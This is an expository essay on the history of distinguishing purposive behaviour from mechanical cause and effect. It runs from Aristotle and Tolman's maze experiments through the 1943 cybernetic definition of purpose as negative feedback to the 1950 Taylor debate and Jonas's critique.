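# How purposive behaviour has been distinguished from mechanical cause and effect, from cybernetics to formal theories of agency

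## What purpose was supposed to add to cause and effect

Purposive behaviour is behaviour directed to an end, such as a cat stalking a mouse or a person walking to a shop for bread. A teleological explanation explains an event by the end it serves or tends to bring about. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, "end", and Ernst von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces it to a Latin treatise that the philosopher Christian Wolff published in 1728. Physics does not use such explanations. Physicists say that a stone falls because something released it and the earth attracts it, not that it falls in order to reach the ground. Since 1943, engineers, psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, computer scientists have tried to explain how the cat differs from the stone without attributing a soul to the cat or assuming that the future can cause present events.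 Many hoped to find the difference in what a system observably does and could do, without appealing to introspection, an approach called objective teleology. The main disagreement has been over how much observed behaviour can show about a system's purposes.

### Earlier causes and final causes

Around 1940 the model of a good explanation came from mechanics, where the state of things at one moment and the laws of motion together determine the state at a later moment. Ignoring air resistance, a stone released at a height *h* lands after a time *t* = √(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 20 metres, that is about two seconds. The height, the release and the earth's attraction are together sufficient for the landing, meaning they guarantee it. A necessary condition must be present for an event but may not guarantee it. Current is necessary for a lamp to light but not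 sufficient, since the bulb may have failed. Cutting the current is sufficient to put the lamp out but not necessary, since a failed bulb does the same. A mechanical explanation ideally gives earlier conditions that are sufficient. In everyday talk, people often call something a cause even when it is not sufficient, and a group of American philosophers later built an account of purpose on causes that are necessary but not sufficient.

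Aristotle allowed four kinds of answer to the question of why a thing is as it is. For a bronze statue, they are the bronze (the material cause), the shape (the formal cause), the sculptor's work (the efficient cause, or source of the change) and what the statue is for (the final cause). In his *Physics*, a man walks for the sake of his health, so health is the final cause of the walk. As von Glasersfeld points out, the Greek term is closer to "explanatory factor" than to "cause", a word that came in with the Latin translations. Modern mechanics kept efficient causes but dropped final ones. Bertrand Russell distinguished two questions that "why?" can stand for: what purpose did this event serve, and what earlier circumstances caused it? He thought experience had shown that only the second leads to scientific knowledge.

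That verdict rested on two objections. First, if the man's later health explains his walk, the effect seems to come before its cause. Second, he may fall ill anyway, and then there is no later health to have caused the walk. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel called the belief that future events bring themselves about a form of superstition. When the agent is a person, both objections are easily met, because the man's wish to be healthy and his belief that walking helps come before he sets out. Von Glasersfeld makes a similar point about someone hunting for lost car keys, whose search depends on past experience, not on a future event.

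The repair is harder to accept for a rat or a growing plant, because it seems to require that they have minds too. Vitalists instead proposed a special force that steers living things towards their ends. But nobody could detect this force apart from the behaviour it was supposed to explain, so it named the puzzle without solving it. By the First World War, some psychologists wanted an alternative to both vitalism and a mechanism that had no room for purpose. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a history and critique of these efforts, cites the Princeton psychologist Howard Warren, who complained in 1916 that neither camp had adequately explained what purpose is. An acceptable account would have to keep the earlier causes and add no new force to them, and it was far from clear what purpose could then add.

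### Functions, designs and a purpose of one's own

Before looking for purpose in a system, an observer has to decide where the system ends. The system consists of the parts whose changes the observer wants to explain, and its environment is whatever lies outside those parts and can affect them. The boundary is partly a choice. Someone studying a heating system, for example, may treat the room as part of the system or as part of the environment it acts on. Behaviour is what an observer can record from outside, which is how the system changes in relation to its environment, while the mechanism is the internal arrangement that produces those changes. A thermostat containing a metal strip that bends as it warms may behave like one containing an electronic sensor. A definition of purpose based only on behaviour can therefore cover both thermostats, and perhaps a rat as well, but it ignores anything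 an observer might have learned by looking inside.

The word "purpose" is also used for three things that are easy to separate. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and had it before anyone knew what hearts do. A corkscrew has a purpose because its designer meant it for drawing corks. A diner who wants wine has a purpose of her own. Her heart pumps without wanting anything, and she may use the corkscrew to prop open a window without changing what its designer meant it for.

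Immanuel Kant's distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purposiveness, which Nahas takes as a starting point, divides cases differently from this list. An extrinsic purpose comes from outside the thing that has it, as a knife's purpose comes from its maker or user. Organisms are intrinsically purposive because they grow, repair themselves and reproduce by their own activity, and each part is both a means and an end for the others. The heart, for example, supplies the lungs with blood and receives oxygen from them. On this view, a heart's function is part of the whole animal's intrinsic purposiveness, although the heart itself has no aims. Intrinsic purposiveness also extends to organisms that don't want anything, such as a rose bush.

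Nahas argues that extrinsic purpose always depends on intrinsic purpose, because a knife can be *for* cutting only if somebody has ends that cutting serves. If so, no study of tools and machines could explain purpose without presupposing it. The argument is strong against anyone who infers a machine's purpose from its usefulness, but weaker against someone who hopes to define having an end of one's own in terms that apply to both animals and machines, because it is then an open question whether a machine could meet the definition.

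### Tolman's rats

Some American psychologists thought that purpose could be observed. Behaviourists studied what animals and people do instead of what people report about their inner experience, and Edward Tolman came to behaviourism with relief. In the autobiographical sketch that makes up most of *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964), he recalls that graduate students at Harvard were told introspection was the method of psychology and duly recorded their subjects' introspections, but could then make little use of them. John B. Watson's behaviourism removed that worry, but Tolman disliked Watson's picture of behaviour as muscle contractions set off by stimuli, which he called "muscle-twitchism". He wanted to identify a response by the change it achieves in the animal's relation to its surroundings, such as getting out of a box.

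Behaviour at that level has two features, which Tolman took from the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry. It is persistent, because the animal keeps trying until it reaches its goal, and it is docile in the old sense of "teachable", because the animal gets better at reaching it. Edward Thorndike's cats showed both features when they tried to escape from a box. Tolman held that nobody can describe such a cat's behaviour without mentioning these features, so purpose belongs in the description whatever the causes turn out to be, and he did not mean that the future escape was one of those causes.

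This leaves it unclear whether an observer sees the purpose or infers it. Nahas recounts that Tolman at first criticised the British psychologist William McDougall for inferring purposes from behaviour, because Tolman thought they were in the behaviour itself. Tolman's student Zing-Yang Kuo replied that Tolman was inferring them too. By 1928 Tolman had accepted this, though he insisted that the inference was objective because it didn't rely on anyone's feelings. He had conceded more than he suggested, because an observer who has to infer a purpose can describe all the behaviour correctly and still get the purpose wrong.

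The best-known evidence for Tolman's side came from mazes. Many psychologists believed that a rat learns a maze as a chain of felt movements, with the bodily sensation of one turn (kinaesthesis) setting off the next. Curtis (1936) reviews the evidence in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*. Watson had deprived different groups of rats of sight, smell, whiskers or much of their hearing, and they ran the maze about as well as before, which seemed to leave felt movement as the main guide. When Watson and Harvey Carr trained rats in a maze with long alleys and then shortened the alleys, the rats ran into the end walls. Other results fitted the theory badly. When Watson put rats down partway along a maze they knew, more than half found their direction without first turning a corner, and rotating the whole maze confused them although the sequence of turns stayed the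 same.

A rat that has learned to run through a maze to a food box will swim there if the experimenter floods the maze. Von Glasersfeld takes the case from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff, who concluded in 1974 that a list of an animal's "responses" in such experiments is really a list of its goals. D. A. Macfarlane reported the experiment in 1930 in *The Rôle of Kinaesthesis in Maze Learning*, part of a series from the University of California, where Tolman taught. Macfarlane was studying the senses, as his title indicates, and *Rodent maze studies* (Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij, 2024) lists his work among the early attempts to find out which of them a rat uses.

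Swimming takes different movements from running and feels different, so the result is strong evidence against a fixed chain of muscle contractions. It does not establish a purpose, because a rat that had learned only "left, right, left" could make the same turns on foot or afloat and would look just as purposeful. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how Tolman's laboratory went on to compare learning a place with learning a turn, using a cross-shaped maze. The experimenters started the rats from opposite arms. In one task the food stayed in the same place, so the correct turn depended on the start; in the other the food moved, so the same turn was always correct. Rats learned the first task much faster, which Tolman took to show that heading for a place comes more naturally to them than repeating a turn. Other laboratories then found that either kind of learning could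 dominate, depending on the amount of training, the visual surroundings and the animal's emotional arousal. Evidently rats can do both, and a correct run through an ordinary maze does not show which they are doing.

Clark Hull, Tolman's main rival, wanted no purposes in the theory. According to Goodman, he advised psychologists to think of an animal as a self-maintaining robot made of materials as unlike themselves as possible, so that they would not read their own thoughts into it. He did not dispute that animals reach ends. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, Hull (1937) borrowed an analogy from the psychologist Albert P. Weiss. Suppose every raindrop somehow reaches the ocean, perhaps by falling from leaf to leaf and then flowing over or under the ground. One could say that reaching the ocean is the purpose of every drop, but this would mean only that virtually all of them get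 there.

### Five cases

A marble in a bowl is a simpler version of Weiss's raindrop. Released anywhere on the side, it rolls down, overshoots and comes to rest at the lowest point, and after a push it rolls back. The marble's position and speed, the slope, gravity and friction are enough to explain each stretch of its path, although it can seem to seek the bottom because it gets there from many starting points and returns after a disturbance. A ridge of clay across the slope can stop it for good.

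A compass needle also swings back after a push, but its resting direction depends on the earth's magnetic field, which is outside the instrument. If someone turns the case, the needle settles along the same line as before. People say that it finds north. Somebody's purpose is certainly involved, because people make compasses to steer by, but it is harder to say whether the needle's swing differs in any important way from the marble's roll.

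A thermostat set to 20 degrees might switch the heating on when the room cools to 19 and off when it warms to 21, and if someone opens a window the heating runs for longer. It seems natural to say that the device is trying to keep the room warm. Its action depends on the gap between the actual temperature and the setting. This arrangement, called negative feedback, was used to define purpose in 1943. Warren and Perry had already thought about self-regulating devices during the First World War. Nahas reports that Warren allowed such a device only the purpose that somebody had given it. Perry agreed that the result stays constant while conditions vary, but saw no reason to say that the device acts for the sake of that result. He thought that acting for the sake of a result required learning, in which an animal tries one action after another and keeps the one that succeeds.

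A homing torpedo, first used by navies in 1943, can steer by the noise of a ship's propellers. When the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it, and anyone watching would say it was chasing the ship. In 1915 the philosopher and psychologist Edwin Holt had imagined a swimming creature that works in a similar way. It has a light-sensitive spot on each side, and each spot drives the fin on the opposite side, so the creature keeps turning back towards a lamp. Holt thought that a creature with only one spot and one fin would merely move, but that adding the second pair produces behaviour, because what the creature does then refers to an object outside it. In the torpedo's case it is unclear which object that is, because a torpedo of this kind will also follow a noisy decoy. Its designer wanted it to hit ships, but its movements fit the goal of reaching the loudest noise at least as well.

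The last case is a person who turns on a light at dusk. We would readily say that she did it in order to see. The fading daylight does not seem sufficient to cause her action, since she could have lit a candle, moved to the window or sat in the dark. But she may have meant to deter burglars or signal to a neighbour, and her hand would have made the same movement. A light-sensitive switch set to close at a certain level of daylight would have lit the lamp at the same moment. Unlike the switch, she can say why she did it, but an observer who has given up introspection has to treat her answer as more behaviour to explain.

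## 1943: purpose defined as control by negative feedback

Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War had to aim at where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived, which could be twenty seconds after firing. They did not know where the pilot intended to fly, so they had to predict his position from the aircraft's path so far. In 1940 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began work on a machine to make this prediction. The project led him and two colleagues to a definition of purpose, which they published in January 1943. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Wiener later named after the Greek word for a steersman.

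### The anti-aircraft predictor

The simplest forecast extends the aircraft's present course in a straight line. Pilots under fire zigzag, but Wiener explains in *Cybernetics* (1948) that their choice of manoeuvres is limited. Too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious and might break up the aircraft, and a pilot under the strain of combat tends to fall back on practised manoeuvres. Wiener therefore hoped to predict the path from its own statistics. He measured how strongly the aircraft's movements at one moment correlated with its movements some seconds later, and calculated the forecast with the smallest average squared error.

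For early trials the engineer Julian Bigelow built an apparatus that produced artificial flight paths. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot, using a control designed to mislead his sense of his own movements. The predictor did well on these tracks. Wiener's report *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942) gives results for twenty-second forecasts on two recorded flights. Counting any burst within 40 yards as a hit, his method scored 43 on the first flight and 48 on the second. A much simpler method, drawing a line from the aircraft's position ten seconds earlier through its present one, scored 41 and 53. Wiener concluded that his method brought no practical improvement.

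In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian Peter Galison recounts that officials nevertheless found the machine's forecasts over a few seconds uncanny, as if it anticipated a person's intentions. But he also points out that the method treated the pilot and aircraft as a single unit. If the aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, it made no difference whether the pilot, a design fault or a periodic gust was the cause. A successful forecast was therefore not evidence of an intention, because the machine could also forecast a regular wobble that nobody intended.

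Thinking about control led Wiener and Bigelow to their lasting idea, that voluntary movement depends on feedback. Someone who picks up a pencil does not command particular muscles, and usually could not name them. The eyes and sensors in the muscles and joints continually register how far the hand still has to go, and the movement reduces that distance. A ship's steering engine also uses feedback, and engineers already knew that if it corrects too abruptly, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further, and the rudder swings wildly. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether any patients' hands swing in the same way when they reach for something. Rosenblueth answered at once that some do. The condition is called purpose tremor, and it often follows damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

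Feedback devices were already old. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering mentions steam-engine governors and household thermostats, and says the new step was to extend the same analysis to animals and people.

### Outputs and inputs

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow begin with a "behaviouristic" method, which separates an object from its surroundings and studies how its output relates to its input, ignoring what lies inside. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They contrast this with a "functional" method, which in their usage studies an object's internal structure rather than what it is for.

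Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought that the broad classes of behaviour were the same in animals and machines, although the two differ greatly in internal structure. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side, whereas a television receiver of the time built up its picture by scanning one point after another, some 20 million a second. They compared the receiver to a retina with a single cone. They accepted that structure mattered, since a machine that follows a light needs something sensitive to light and some way of using the signal.

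This was a more ambitious form of behaviourism. Nahas quotes a 1942 letter in which Wiener complained to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that no behaviourist had ever really understood the possibilities of behaviour.

### From thrown stones to cats

The classification first divides behaviour into active and passive according to the source of its energy, then divides one of the halves again, and so on. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy of its output, perhaps from a store filled earlier. In passive behaviour the energy comes directly from outside, as when somebody throws a stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as when a bird soars on the wind. The marble in its bowl is presumably passive too, so the scheme conveniently excludes it before the question of goals arises. But the scheme also excludes the soaring bird, which may well be hunting. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener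 amended the scheme to allow for purposeful passive behaviour.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". (Ackoff later used "purposeful" more narrowly.) A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They held that some machines are not purposeful in this sense. People design roulette wheels to have no goal. A clock has a designer with a purpose, and it runs in an orderly way, but it does not run towards a final condition. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but it can also be fired at random. They did call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", though they meant much less by this than Kant did. The torpedo does not grow or repair itself, but reaching a target is part of how it works and not just a use somebody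 makes of it.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues then divided purposeful behaviour by whether it involves feedback. Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, part of the output returns to the input with the same sign and adds to it. In negative feedback, the gap between the object's present state and its goal controls what the object does, so the output gets smaller as the goal gets nearer. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Their examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback include a snake striking at a frog and a frog striking at a fly. The strike is probably too quick for a signal to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before it ends.

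Some feedback behaviour is also predictive. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because scent gives it information about place but not time. The cat makes a first-order prediction, because it anticipates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order of prediction. Rosenblueth and his colleagues guessed that a rat or a dog could not manage the third or fourth order, and that this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals. They offered no experiments to support this, but hoped the orders would suggest increasingly complex tests of behaviour.

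Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that their divisions of behaviour were arbitrary. Each one picks out a feature that interested them and groups together everything that lacks it. They could equally have sorted behaviour by whether output is proportional to input.

### The arithmetic of correction

Simple arithmetic shows how negative feedback works and how it fails. Suppose a machine measures its distance from the goal, its error *e*, and at each step corrects by *k* times that error. The new error is *e* − *ke*, or (1 − *k*)*e*. Each step therefore multiplies the error by (1 − *k*), and *n* steps multiply it by (1 − *k*)ⁿ. A minus sign means the machine has gone past the goal.

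| *k* | Multiplier | Error, starting from 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Approaches from one side |
| 1 | 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | Arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots, but settles |
| 2 | −1 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Swings for ever |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Swings more and more widely |

The error shrinks to zero only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. In the last row, every correction points towards the goal but is too large. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the same multiplier for a robot meant to stop at a set distance from a wall. If the robot is one metre too far away and adjusts its speed every tenth of a second, the ideal setting sends it forward at ten metres per second, and it arrives in a single step.

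The last row resembles a patient whom Rosenblueth and his colleagues described. He has no obvious disturbance of movement at rest, but when he tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings back and forth, more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They found the likeness to a badly adjusted machine so vivid that they proposed that a main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. Wiener later contrasted this patient with one whose spinal cord no longer carries sensations from the legs. That man has to watch his feet as he walks, and falls if blindfolded, because hardly any information about errors in his movement reaches his brain from his legs.

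The table leaves out several things that matter in a real arm, above all delay. Suppose each correction depends on the error one step earlier. If the error has been steady at 8 and *k* is 1, the perfect setting without delay, the error runs 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8 and never settles. With *k* at 1.5, it runs 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29, and the swings grow. A correction that arrives late enough adds to the error instead of reducing it. Rosenblueth and his colleagues allowed for something like this when they wrote that poorly damped feedback can turn from negative to positive at certain frequencies.

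So a growing tremor can come from corrections that are too strong or too late, and an observer can't tell which by watching the glass spill. Recent experiments point to lateness. *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching* (Zimmet, Cao and colleagues, 2020) compared eleven patients with eleven healthy people as they followed an unpredictably moving dot by bending one elbow. The patients' corrections were as strong as those of the healthy group but lagged further behind. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 patients and 18 healthy people in virtual reality. The researchers jittered the cursor that showed the hand's position, which let them separate how people corrected errors from how they followed the target. The patients' corrections took 144 milliseconds,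 compared with 123 for the healthy group, and were about a quarter weaker. When the researchers simulated patients with corrections of normal strength, tracking became slightly worse, so the weakness may be a way of coping with the delay. In the 1970s the control theorist William Powers made deliberate disturbance of this kind a test of purpose.

The table also leaves out anticipation. When a healthy person bends an elbow quickly, the braking muscle contracts before the movement has stretched it, so the contraction cannot be a reflex triggered by the stretch. The review *Cerebellar syndromes* describes an experiment in which this contraction came late in cerebellar patients, and it treats their condition as a disorder of prediction. A real arm also has many joints. Wiener thought that the feedback guiding a voluntary movement needs support from other feedbacks that maintain posture, much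 as a ship steered by a gyrocompass needs a second feedback to hold its course. The 1943 proposal correctly connected the tremor with faulty control, but reaching for a glass involves more than correcting errors as they appear.

### Teleology without a future cause

The values of *k* and the first error determine every later number in the table, so a feedback machine can be fully deterministic. Rosenblueth and his colleagues concluded that teleology is compatible with determinism and opposed only to non-teleology. A clock and a homing torpedo may both obey deterministic laws, but the torpedo differs in that its present error controls what it does next.

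This definition deals with the two old objections to final causes. The torpedo turns because of an error that exists now, so no future event has to act on the present. The explanation doesn't depend on a hit, so it still holds if the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought that teleology had been discredited mainly because people had defined it to include a cause that comes after its effect. They regretted that when scientists rejected that kind of cause, they also dropped purpose.

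They also made a stronger claim, that purposefulness as they defined it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas considers three readings. They may have been contrasting the circular causation of a feedback loop with the ordinary one-way kind, but the claim covers all purposeful behaviour, including the kind without feedback. They may have meant that talk of purpose describes behaviour without explaining it. Or they may have thought that causes belong to the study of internal structure and purposes to the study of behaviour, so that it is a mistake to look for a purpose among the causes. Nahas thinks the third reading is the most likely, and it fits their closing sentence, which assigns teleology to behaviour. It fits the rest of the essay less well, because they had defined an output as a change that the object *produces* and an input as an event that *modifies* the object,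 both causal terms. The argument from present errors does not depend on the claim of independence and is more convincing than that claim.

### Does all purpose need feedback, and who decides the goal?

Rosenblueth and his colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but then described a class of purposeful behaviour that has none. The sentence after the quoted one suggests a way to reconcile these claims, because it requires signals from the goal only "at some time". A snake striking at a frog, for example, sees the frog before it strikes, even if nothing can correct the strike once it has begun. Nahas therefore thinks that they used "feedback" in two senses, one for a signal that starts an action and one for signals that keep adjusting it. But they defined negative feedback as control of an object's behaviour by the remaining error, so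 a signal that only starts an action does not qualify.

Another of their examples, a machine set to strike a luminous object although it is insensitive to light, is harder to reconcile with the requirement of feedback. The machine never receives a signal from its goal, and somebody else has aimed it. That makes it very like the gun, which they had said does not have a goal of its own. Yet they still called the machine purposeful and still held that purpose requires feedback.

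There is a similar tension over whether an observer reads purpose into behaviour or the purpose is really there. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow counted behaviour as purposeful if it *may be interpreted* as directed to a goal, and they conceded that this was so vague as to be "operationally largely meaningless". Yet they also called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. They argued that a person who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the movements follow automatically. They suggested that physiologists who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had failed to explain voluntary action because the current sets off the pathways to the muscles but not a purpose.

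If that is right, purpose is a matter of fact, and an observer can be mistaken about it. But the evidence for this comes from people's awareness of their own voluntary acts and from events inside the brain, both of which the behaviouristic method had excluded. The evidence is also about people, so it does not show that a torpedo has a purpose in the same sense.

Negative feedback was supposed to make the idea of purpose more precise, and to some extent it did, because an observer can move the target while the torpedo is under way and see whether its course changes. But to say what error the torpedo is correcting, the observer has to know which state counts as no error, and Rosenblueth and his colleagues defined this as "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Until somebody releases a decoy, the noise-seeking torpedo's error is the same whether its goal is to hit a ship or to reach the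 loudest noise.

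## 1950 to 1953: whether the machine has the purpose or the observer supplies it

An observer has to decide what a machine's goal is before measuring its error, which raises the question of where that goal comes from. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried a three-part argument about this. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the 1943 definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Rosenblueth and Wiener defended it in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and Taylor answered them in a rejoinder. He suspected that people who find goals in machines have put them there. In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that machines would lack purposes of their own even if their goals were perfectly definite.

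The 1943 essay had since become more important. Nahas recounts that in 1944 Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the computer designer Howard Aiken planned a Teleological Society to study how people and animals achieve their purposes and how machines could imitate them. Wiener's *Cybernetics* then presented the essay as a programme for a large body of experiments, and Taylor said he examined it because its influence was growing. By then the cyberneticians were already losing interest in teleology. Nahas suggests that from 1948 the word "information" replaced "teleology" as the link between machines and living things.

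### Still objects and stopped clocks

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor left "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". He had objected even to the word "behaviour". The 1943 essay defined it as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings, so, as Taylor pointed out, a perfectly still object behaves if the things around it move. A boulder, for example, behaves when a leaf floats past it. This does little harm to the 1943 account of purpose, which counted only active behaviour as purposeful, because the boulder supplies no energy and so its behaviour is passive. But in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that passive behaviour could be purposeful, so they could no longer rule out the boulder on that ground.

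The definition of a goal caused more trouble, because it used the word "correlation" for the relation that the object finally reaches. Taylor noted that the word appears only once in the essay, undefined, and he took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But any two things stand in some relation. A clock that runs down at midnight ends in a definite relation to the start of a new day, and its behaviour is active because its energy comes from its own spring. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had denied that a clock runs towards a final condition, but their definition gives no reason why stopping at midnight is not one. The definition also fits a thermostat badly, because the heating keeps switching on and off and never reaches a final condition.

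Taylor also attacked the 1943 essay's treatment of vague and general terms. A general word such as "animal" covers both mice and whales but leaves few doubtful cases, while a vague word such as "tall" leaves many. The essay had admitted that its definition of purposeful behaviour was vague but kept it because the concept was useful. A definition meant to cover both cats and torpedoes can reasonably be general. Vagueness is more damaging, because two observers could disagree about whether a clock is purposeful without either being mistaken.

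Negative feedback excludes the clock, since the time left until midnight does not control how fast the hands move. Whether it excludes everything that it should is less clear. Taylor restated the idea by saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. This is looser than the 1943 wording, which mentions an error and a goal, but some ordinary physical processes seem to fit both versions. A droplet of fine mist speeds up as it falls, and air resistance grows with its speed. If *v* is its speed, *m* its mass and *c* the strength of the resistance, then

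d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*c*/*m*)*v* = −(*c*/*m*)(*v* − *v*\*), where *v*\* = *mg*/*c*.

The last expression has the form of error correction. The droplet's acceleration is proportional to the gap between its speed and the steady speed *v*\*, and reduces that gap. If something knocks the droplet downwards, it slows back towards *v*\*. An observer could describe it as aiming at *v*\*, although nobody would say it wants to fall at that speed.

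Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal, and that a droplet receives none. But air resistance depends on the droplet's speed, so an opponent could call it a signal. To explain why it is only a force, Rosenblueth and colleagues would have to refer to the mechanism inside a device that uses signals, and their behaviouristic method excluded such mechanisms.

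Taylor's main worry was that it is hard to identify the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The alternative seemed to be to count whatever results as the goal, but then a torpedo that missed its target and sank would have been seeking the seabed.

*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, uses a lavatory cistern to show how a feedback loop works. When the water falls after a flush, a float falls with it and opens a valve. Water runs in, the float rises, and the valve closes. The water level at which the valve closes depends on where the float sits on the link that joins it to the valve. Anyone can find this level by letting out some water and waiting, without asking what the owner wants. It is distinct from the level the water actually reaches, because a large leak can keep the water below it indefinitely.

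So feedback can give a device a reference level that does not depend on anyone's present wishes. Many cisterns also have a line inside that marks the best level for flushing. If the float is badly set, the water settles above or below that line, and the owner says the cistern is not working properly. But the valve still closes where its float makes it close, and only the owner judges that level to be wrong.

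### A car following a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a driver. The man has much the same problem in both cases. He needs to know how quickly the car reacts when he turns, and whether it can follow him behind a tree.

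This is a good argument for putting the two cars in one category, and Rosenblueth and Wiener defended the category as useful. They held that the only fruitful methods for studying human and animal behaviour are those that also work for machines. The comparison between a patient's tremor and a badly adjusted steering engine supports them, since it led to measurements of the strength and delay of the patient's corrections.

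Nahas distinguishes two kinds of analogy. One lists known similarities between two things and infers further ones. People once argued this way that Mars and Saturn were probably inhabited, because they orbit the sun and have moons, as the earth does. The other kind compares two relations. For example, someone might reason that gloves fit hands as socks fit feet, and so will keep them warm. Nahas reads the 1943 essay as an argument of the second kind. The car example also fits, because the mechanism's steering depends on the man's movements, just as the driver's does. Pointing out that drivers are made of flesh therefore doesn't refute the analogy. But the analogy gives no reason to think that the mechanism resembles the driver in other ways, such as wanting the man dead.

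The example also does not answer Taylor's main worry, because it assumes the "clear purpose" from the start. A bystander sees only a car that turns when a man turns. The driver may want to run him down, see where he goes, or return his wallet. Until the car reaches him, all three purposes could produce the same path. The bystander would learn something from seeing the car stop beside a dropped wallet, but Taylor could ask for a further observation of this kind in every case.

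A driver may also recognise the man as her brother and brake. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that this is simply more behaviour, and that a more elaborate mechanism could recognise faces too. That defence is reasonable, but it means that "no important difference" holds only for the stretch of behaviour under study, and that someone has to choose how long that stretch is.

They had also criticised Taylor for attacking their account of purpose without offering his own. In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted that this made his paper less interesting but did not think it weakened his criticisms. He was right, because a stopped clock can be a counterexample to a definition of purpose even if nobody has a better definition.

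### Taylor's beliefs and desires

Taylor then defined behaviour as purposeful if the agent desires some future state of affairs and behaves in a way that it believes will bring that state about. He took the idea from the philosopher C. J. Ducasse, who had published a similar analysis in 1926. Taylor's definition excludes the droplet and the clock. It also covers searches for things that do not exist, which were a problem for any definition that required a relation to a real object.

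Taylor also complained that an article published in 1917 had already reviewed a thesis virtually identical to the cybernetic one, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among its examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry wanted to study purpose as an objective phenomenon, but his provisional definition was closer to Taylor's. He held that an action is purposive if it occurs because it agrees with the agent's expectation. On this view, a woman who presses a lamp's switch in order to see does so because she expects light. If someone had swapped the switches and she started the fan instead, the purpose of her action would still have been to see.

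An observer can't see an expectation or a desire, and Taylor accepted that we infer other people's purposes from what they do, although we need not watch ourselves to learn our own. He used "belief" and "desire" very broadly. He said, for example, that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair.

This makes the definition fit much ordinary human behaviour, since people rarely think about chairs before sitting down. But it also makes machines harder to exclude. If sitting down is enough to show a tacit belief about a chair, one could say that a torpedo turning towards a decoy tacitly believes a ship is there. Taylor would reply that a torpedo has no beliefs. He may well have been right, but he could not have learned this from the torpedo's path. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later based an account of belief on how well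 such attributions predict behaviour.

### Serving a purpose and having one

If the car runs the man down, the police arrest the driver or, if there was only a mechanism, look for whoever built it or sent it out. Jonas made a similar distinction in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), where he argued that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it, and improving its steering only makes it serve them better.

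Jonas accepted that a machine with feedback resembles an animal in connecting sensing with movement. But he thought the machine lacked an animal's reason for sensing and moving, which is that it needs food and hunger makes it care about finding some. He connected this need with the way organisms exist. A machine exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas an organism has to keep going to exist at all. Because it can fail to keep going, it has something at stake in what it does.

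The patient with purpose tremor supports part of this. When he reaches for the glass, he controls his movement poorly, but he still wants to drink. A good prosthetic arm might correct its errors much better than he does without wanting water. Good control and purpose can therefore each occur without the other, at least if we trust what the patient tells us.

An obvious engineering answer was to build a machine with needs. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, known as tortoises, that explored a room and returned to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Their behaviour changed with their own energy supplies, much as an animal's does. But a tortoise that fails to reach the hutch merely stops, and someone can recharge it the next day, so Jonas could say that it has lost nothing.

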